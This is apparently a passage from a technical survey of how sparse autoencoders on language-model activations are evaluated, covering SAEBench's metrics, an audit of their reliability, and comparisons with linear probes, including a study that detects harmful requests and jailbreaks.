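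This guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, the number of features it covers is proportional to √m, so it covers only 10 times as many features for a dictionary 100 times larger. In SynthSAEBench's standard data, about nine active features per sample fall outside the 4,096 most common, and the most common feature is active on only 40% of samples. On this data, the condition would cover no features unless C were below about 0.05. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

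The theory makes three predictions, which they tested on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents:

- **Latents in small SAEs should persist in all larger ones.** About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in each of the five larger SAEs.
- **SAEs trained on different data should share the features common in both.** Pairs of SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal components the figure was at most 15%, and usually close to zero.
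- **Large enough SAEs should recover both parent and child features.** On labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, the best latents detected every level most accurately at 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

The third prediction implies that a general latent can disappear as SAEs grow and later return. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on 88–100% of the examples beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 latents, the best general latent still fired on every "ah" example but on only 24–39% of each other group, which had separate latents. With 131,072 latents, a general latent again fired on at least 93% of each group. This drop in coverage disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest ones, so it came mainly from too low an L0 rather than from the width.

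These results conflict less with Paulo and Belrose's than they seem to, because the percentage of shared latents can fall while their number rises. For example, if two small SAEs share half of 8,000 latents and two larger ones share 40% of 32,000, the number shared rises from 4,000 to 12,800. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on residual-stream activations, which most SAE research uses.

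### Consistency as a standard score

Song and colleagues propose routinely reporting agreement between training runs, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their score is the MCC, computed against a second SAE's dictionary instead of the true features. It needs no threshold, but it averages over all latents, so they recommend breaking it down by how often latents are active. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the overall score was about 0.80. Matched latents active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active group.

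Some researchers object that an SAE can be useful without being reproducible. Song and colleagues agree when the SAE is used for exploration, but argue that claims about a model's safety or the causes of its behaviour should rest on latents that recur across training runs.

Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were the most consistent, whereas L1 SAEs were more stable in tests by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each method its highest agreement, so the methods were not compared at equal sparsity. Their L1 SAEs also had many rarely active latents, which lowered the average consistency score. Comparisons of consistency therefore need the same controls for sparsity and dead latents as any other comparison of SAEs.

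When an SAE had as many latents as the synthetic data had features, agreement between runs rose during training along with recovery of the true features. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 features, its MCC with the true features was 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. Recovery depended on the best 80 latents, while agreement also counted the spare ones, which had no unique features to learn. Some disagreement can therefore be harmless, although Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a prerequisite for finding the true features.

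High agreement can also be misleading, because every run has the same training objective and can make the same mistake. Two well-trained SAEs could both learn the merged comma latent from the earlier example and agree perfectly. Similarly, repeating principal component analysis on the same data gives the same directions whether or not they are features.

Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can produce different codes for the same activation, so Nelson and colleagues compare the codes from different runs as well as the decoder directions.

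## SAEBench and the audit of its metrics

Latents can agree across training runs without being correct, so researchers also test them on tasks with known answers, such as recognizing the language of a text. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, now the standard suite of such tests, because researchers had compared most new types of SAE mainly on the sparsity–fidelity curve. It has eight metrics: loss recovered, sparse probing, automatic descriptions, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP), absorption and unlearning.

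SAEBench compares over 200 SAEs of seven types: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka and P-anneal, whose penalty gradually changes from the L1 norm to something closer to a count of active latents. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a target L0 between 20 and 640, and reconstructed activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

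### How the tasks work

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. For each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a biography describes a nurse, SAEBench averages each latent's activation over the text and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a classifier on those latents alone. The main results use a single latent.

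In the automatic description test, a language model (GPT-4o mini) describes a latent from passages that activate it, then uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages also activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. Ten of the 14 passages are random, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 71%.

RAVEL measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others. The researchers copy selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan, then check whether it still gives French as the language of Paris. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves the other facts.

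SCR starts with a deliberately biased classifier. The researchers train it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then set the latents most closely linked to gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data:

$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

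If the biased classifier has an accuracy of 0.60, zeroing the latents raises it to 0.74, and a classifier trained without the bias reaches 0.95, the score is (0.74 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 0.4.

TPP extends this idea to data without a built-in bias. The researchers train one classifier for each class, such as dentists or architects, and zero the latents most relevant to one class. If zeroing the dentist latents lowers the accuracy of the dentist classifier by 0.10 and that of the others by 0.02 on average, the score is 0.08. Both SCR and TPP depend on how many latents the researchers zero, which is 20 in their main results.

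The absorption metric uses the first letters of words. A linear probe on the model's activations provides a direction for, say, "starts with S". On words where the SAE's main latents for that letter contribute too little along this direction, the metric measures how much other latents contribute instead:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{contribution of other latents}}{\text{contribution of other latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}$$

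If the main latent contributes 0.5 and a latent for the word "short" contributes 1.5, absorption is 0.75. SAEBench reports one minus the average absorption, so a higher score is better.

The unlearning metric measures how much setting selected latents to negative values lowers the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology, provided that accuracy on unrelated questions stays above 99%.

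### Fifth on the curve, first on five metrics

Among SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, especially at an L0 between 40 and 200. But at an L0 below 100, they ranked fifth of seven on loss recovered, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs.

This lead often disappeared at an L0 above 200 and was smaller in narrower dictionaries. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the supervised tests to work well. Wider dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and description scores, but most SAE types other than Matryoshka got worse on absorption and SCR as width increased.

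Details of training can reverse a ranking. In the December 2024 test version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other types. Karvonen and colleagues then improved how they trained these SAEs and found that the new ones had the most absorption of any type. They believe the earlier SAEs looked better than they were because a large share of their latents were dead.

SAEBench also reports variance explained, but the paper doesn't define it. The code originally computed an error ratio for each token and averaged them, instead of computing one ratio over the whole dataset. In the earlier example with one massive activation, this gives an FVU of 0.156 instead of 0.003. SAEBench leaves out special tokens such as the start token, which removes many but not all massive activations. One user got nonsensical results when comparing SAEBench's figures with figures computed over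 the whole dataset, and proposed that the developers change the formula or offer both. The package's page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, warns that the code will keep changing and points to a separate branch that reproduces the paper's results. Figures from different versions are therefore comparable only if the versions used the same formula.

### Five requirements for a metric

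SAEBench can guide the development of SAEs only if its scores are reliable. Chanin, one of its developers, audited six of its evaluations in May 2026 against five requirements:

- The score rises with the SAE's true quality, where that is known.
- It improves as the SAE trains.
- Scoring the same SAE again with a different random seed gives nearly the same result.
- Differences between SAEs are much larger than the random changes in one SAE's score during training.
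- Settings that should be interchangeable, such as the number of latents zeroed, give the same ranking.

The six evaluations were sparse probing, automatic descriptions, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sae-probes (a later version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five). Chanin left out absorption, which diagnoses one specific failure, and unlearning, which needs a chat model.

No single set of SAEs can test all five requirements, so the audit has three parts: scoring one SAE repeatedly, comparing scores with known quality on synthetic data, and following SAEs through training.

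### Scoring one SAE five times

For the first test, Chanin scored a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents five times. Any differences between the results come from the evaluation itself, for example from the random choice of test texts. If one score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 σ. Because five runs give only a rough estimate s of σ, Chanin uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom to find the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level:

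$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
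| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With 10 latents zeroed, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than the score itself. RAVEL is steady partly because when one of its two components is too high, the other tends to be too low. Each component on its own has a standard deviation of nearly 0.02.

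Repeating the evaluation helps. With S runs for each SAE, the threshold becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

This is about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five. (The paper gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from its formula.) These thresholds are approximate, because σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times s. The noise also differed by up to a factor of about two between the four SAEs that Chanin tested this way.

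Description scores have low noise only when researchers keep the procedure fixed. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the procedure on two language models and found that procedural choices accounted for most of the variation in scores. Description scores from different papers may therefore differ even if the latents are equally easy to describe.

### Which weights a score depends on

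Chanin also deliberately damaged an SAE by shuffling its decoder, which gave each latent the direction of another. The SAE could no longer reconstruct anything sensible, but its encoder was intact. A second SAE had random weights and a threshold chosen to match the original's L0.

| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
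| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder left the sparse probing, sae-probes and description scores almost unchanged, because these metrics depend only on the encoder. All three also have high minimum scores. Random weights are enough to reach an accuracy of 0.74, and the random SAE's description score of 0.69 is about what a judge would get by always answering "no".

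### Scores compared with known quality

The second test used SynthSAEBench, whose true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five types and seven L0 values from 15 to 45, and built artificial versions of the tasks. One sparse probing task was to detect whether a particular feature was active. Others used combinations of features, because a human concept like "the letter L" may correspond to several features in a model, such as capital and lowercase L.

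The audit measures agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if a metric ranks the SAEs in the same order as their true quality and −1 if it reverses the order. A metric passed if it agreed with either the MCC or F1. Sparse probing did reasonably well. With 16 latents, its correlation with the MCC was 0.49 for single features and 0.82 for combinations of common and rare features. The single-feature tasks were too easy, since nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Some of the agreement may come from L0, because the MCC rises slightly or levels off as L0 increases, and extra active latents can also help a classifier.

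SCR and TPP did worse. These are their rank correlations with the MCC for different numbers of zeroed latents:

| Metric | 10 latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, the 4,096 most common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rarer features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The rarer features were meant as a control, since an SAE with 4,096 latents should have few latents for them. Yet TPP correlated better with the MCC on these features than on the common ones. With 10 latents zeroed, TPP on the common features also had a correlation of −0.69 with F1.

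Chanin then used SCR to score a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each of the 4,096 most common features and exactly the right activations. Even with 10 latents zeroed, the setting where SCR correlated best with the MCC, this dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is likely because a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for a spurious feature, so zeroing nine others removes information the classifier could use. Zeroing 500 latents would remove much more of it, which may explain the negative correlation.

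SCR's correlation with the MCC also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of the synthetic data. Chanin considers this range too large for the random choice of tasks to explain. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation computed from five items can easily be far from its true value.

### Following SAEs through training

For the third test, Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 50 or 100 active latents, and scored the four SAEs repeatedly as each trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Most metrics improved during training. TPP scores computed by zeroing 10 or fewer latents also improved, but those computed by zeroing 50 or more fell in all four SAEs.

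Even with 10 latents zeroed, SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs. In one, it dropped by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the period measured, three times the smallest reliable difference. SCR also fell in both with 20 latents, the number Karvonen and colleagues use. Taken at face value, these scores would mean training made the SAEs worse.

To measure how well each metric separated the four SAEs, Chanin divided the spread between their average scores by the random variation in each SAE's score around its own trend. This ratio was 14.2 for both MSE and variance explained, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for sparse probing, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for descriptions. When the ratio is near 1, the ranking of the SAEs can easily change from one checkpoint to the next.

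These four SAEs were deliberately very different. Researchers usually compare more similar ones, so Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many smaller dictionaries, from one to four, each training step sampled. With three training runs per version, the variation in each score could be split into three parts:

$$\text{share due to version} = \frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

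In simulations with purely random scores, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven of the 34 scores passed that mark:

| Score | Share of variation due to version |
|---|---|
| Share of latents that are alive | 0.78 |
| Cosine similarity of activation and reconstruction | 0.40 |
| Variance explained | 0.39 |
| MSE | 0.39 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.27 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.25 |
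| RAVEL | 0.25 |

The model's loss with the SAE spliced in reached only 0.16. For sparse probing with one latent, the version explained 5% of the variation and the training seed explained 71%. Different metrics' rankings of the versions were nearly unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs.

### A steady score can favour the wrong SAE

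Squared error was the steadiest score and the best at telling SAEs apart. It ranked the four Matryoshka versions in the same order in all three runs, with the version that sampled one smaller dictionary first. But sae-probes with five latents ranked the version that sampled two first in every run. A Matryoshka SAE loses some accuracy because its smaller dictionaries have to be useful on their own, so squared error may just measure how much accuracy each version lost.

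Chanin does not report how squared error correlated with MCC or F1 across the 35 synthetic SAEs. Squared error can be a poor measure of feature recovery, as it was for Matching Pursuit SAEs on SynthSAEBench and in Korznikov and colleagues' test with 3,200 known features. Repeating an evaluation reduces noise but can't correct a metric's bias toward merged features.

Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the task metrics. Matryoshka SAEs led on five metrics, including SCR and TPP. Without those two, they still lead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, although the audit did not cover absorption.

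Apart from the repeated scoring, the audit's tests on real activations used only one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The four very different SAEs had one training run each, and three runs per version are the minimum for separating the effects of version and seed. The audit could check whether a metric tracked true quality only on synthetic data, which could not test RAVEL or automatic descriptions because they need a real model or real text. RAVEL's steadiness, like that of squared error, is therefore not evidence that it gives higher scores to correct latents.

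### SAEs against ordinary probes

SAEBench compares SAEs mainly with one another. Researchers who want to detect a concept can also train a linear probe directly on the activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with such probes on the 113 datasets that sae-probes later adopted. They expected SAEs to help most when a probe might learn the wrong thing, so they tested four difficult conditions: little training data, rare positive examples, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

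On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they trained classifiers on 16 or 128 SAE latents and compared them with logistic regression and four other standard methods. Picking the best of many SAEs after seeing the test results would make the comparison unfair, so for most conditions they chose the best method for each dataset on validation data. They did this once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without, then compared the two choices on test data.

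When data was plentiful and balanced, this procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs did not improve overall performance when data was scarce or unbalanced either. Validation data would be misleading when labels are wrong or test texts are altered, so for those cases Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

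For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the test texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent responded to the English phrase rather than to its meaning.

An apparent advantage for SAEs also shrank when the baseline improved. SAE classifiers that used each latent's maximum over the whole text beat probes on the last token in 19.6% of cases. This fell to 8.7% when the probes could also use the whole text.

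The same study tested whether newer types of SAE were more useful. It used SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on Gemma 2 2B, covering eight methods published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer methods did slightly better with 16 latents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of these methods were developed to improve the sparsity–fidelity curve, so better curves did not reliably lead to better classifiers.

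Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that such evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use clean labels and test data similar to the training data. But Kantamneni and colleagues tested noisy labels and altered texts, and a team at Google DeepMind focused on data unlike the training data.

In a 2025 research update, that team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the training data. A linear probe still had an AUC above 0.99 on this test. Classifiers using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, they fit it and did well on similar test data, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar data. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about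 half the gap to the linear probe.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. For the original Gemma Scope SAE, this lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The reconstructions had therefore lost information, and a test on familiar data alone would barely have shown it.

These comparisons measure usefulness more directly than they measure recovery. Unlike an SAE, a probe has labels for the exact concept it must detect. Supervised probes are almost perfect even on synthetic data that satisfies all the assumptions behind SAEs, so a perfect dictionary could do little better. Smith and colleagues are no longer sure whether even an ideal SAE should do better on unfamiliar data. Harmful intent may also be a mixture of too many concepts for a few latents to capture.

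SAEs did help both groups find problems in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmless from harmful requests responded to question marks. It worked well because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws before the final comparison, and the corrections probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could reveal such flaws too.

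Smith and colleagues also criticize the usual average of description scores, which gives every latent equal weight. An SAE could use most of its latents for specific word pairs, which are easy to describe, and rely on a few uninterpretable latents that are active almost everywhere for reconstruction. Its average score would be high, although most of the latents active on any given text would be impossible to describe. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each latent is active.

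After these results and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring models and data. It advised researchers to put less effort into improving the sparsity–fidelity curve and more into measuring and fixing the flaws that limit SAEs in practice. It cited the progress of Matryoshka SAEs on absorption as an encouraging example.
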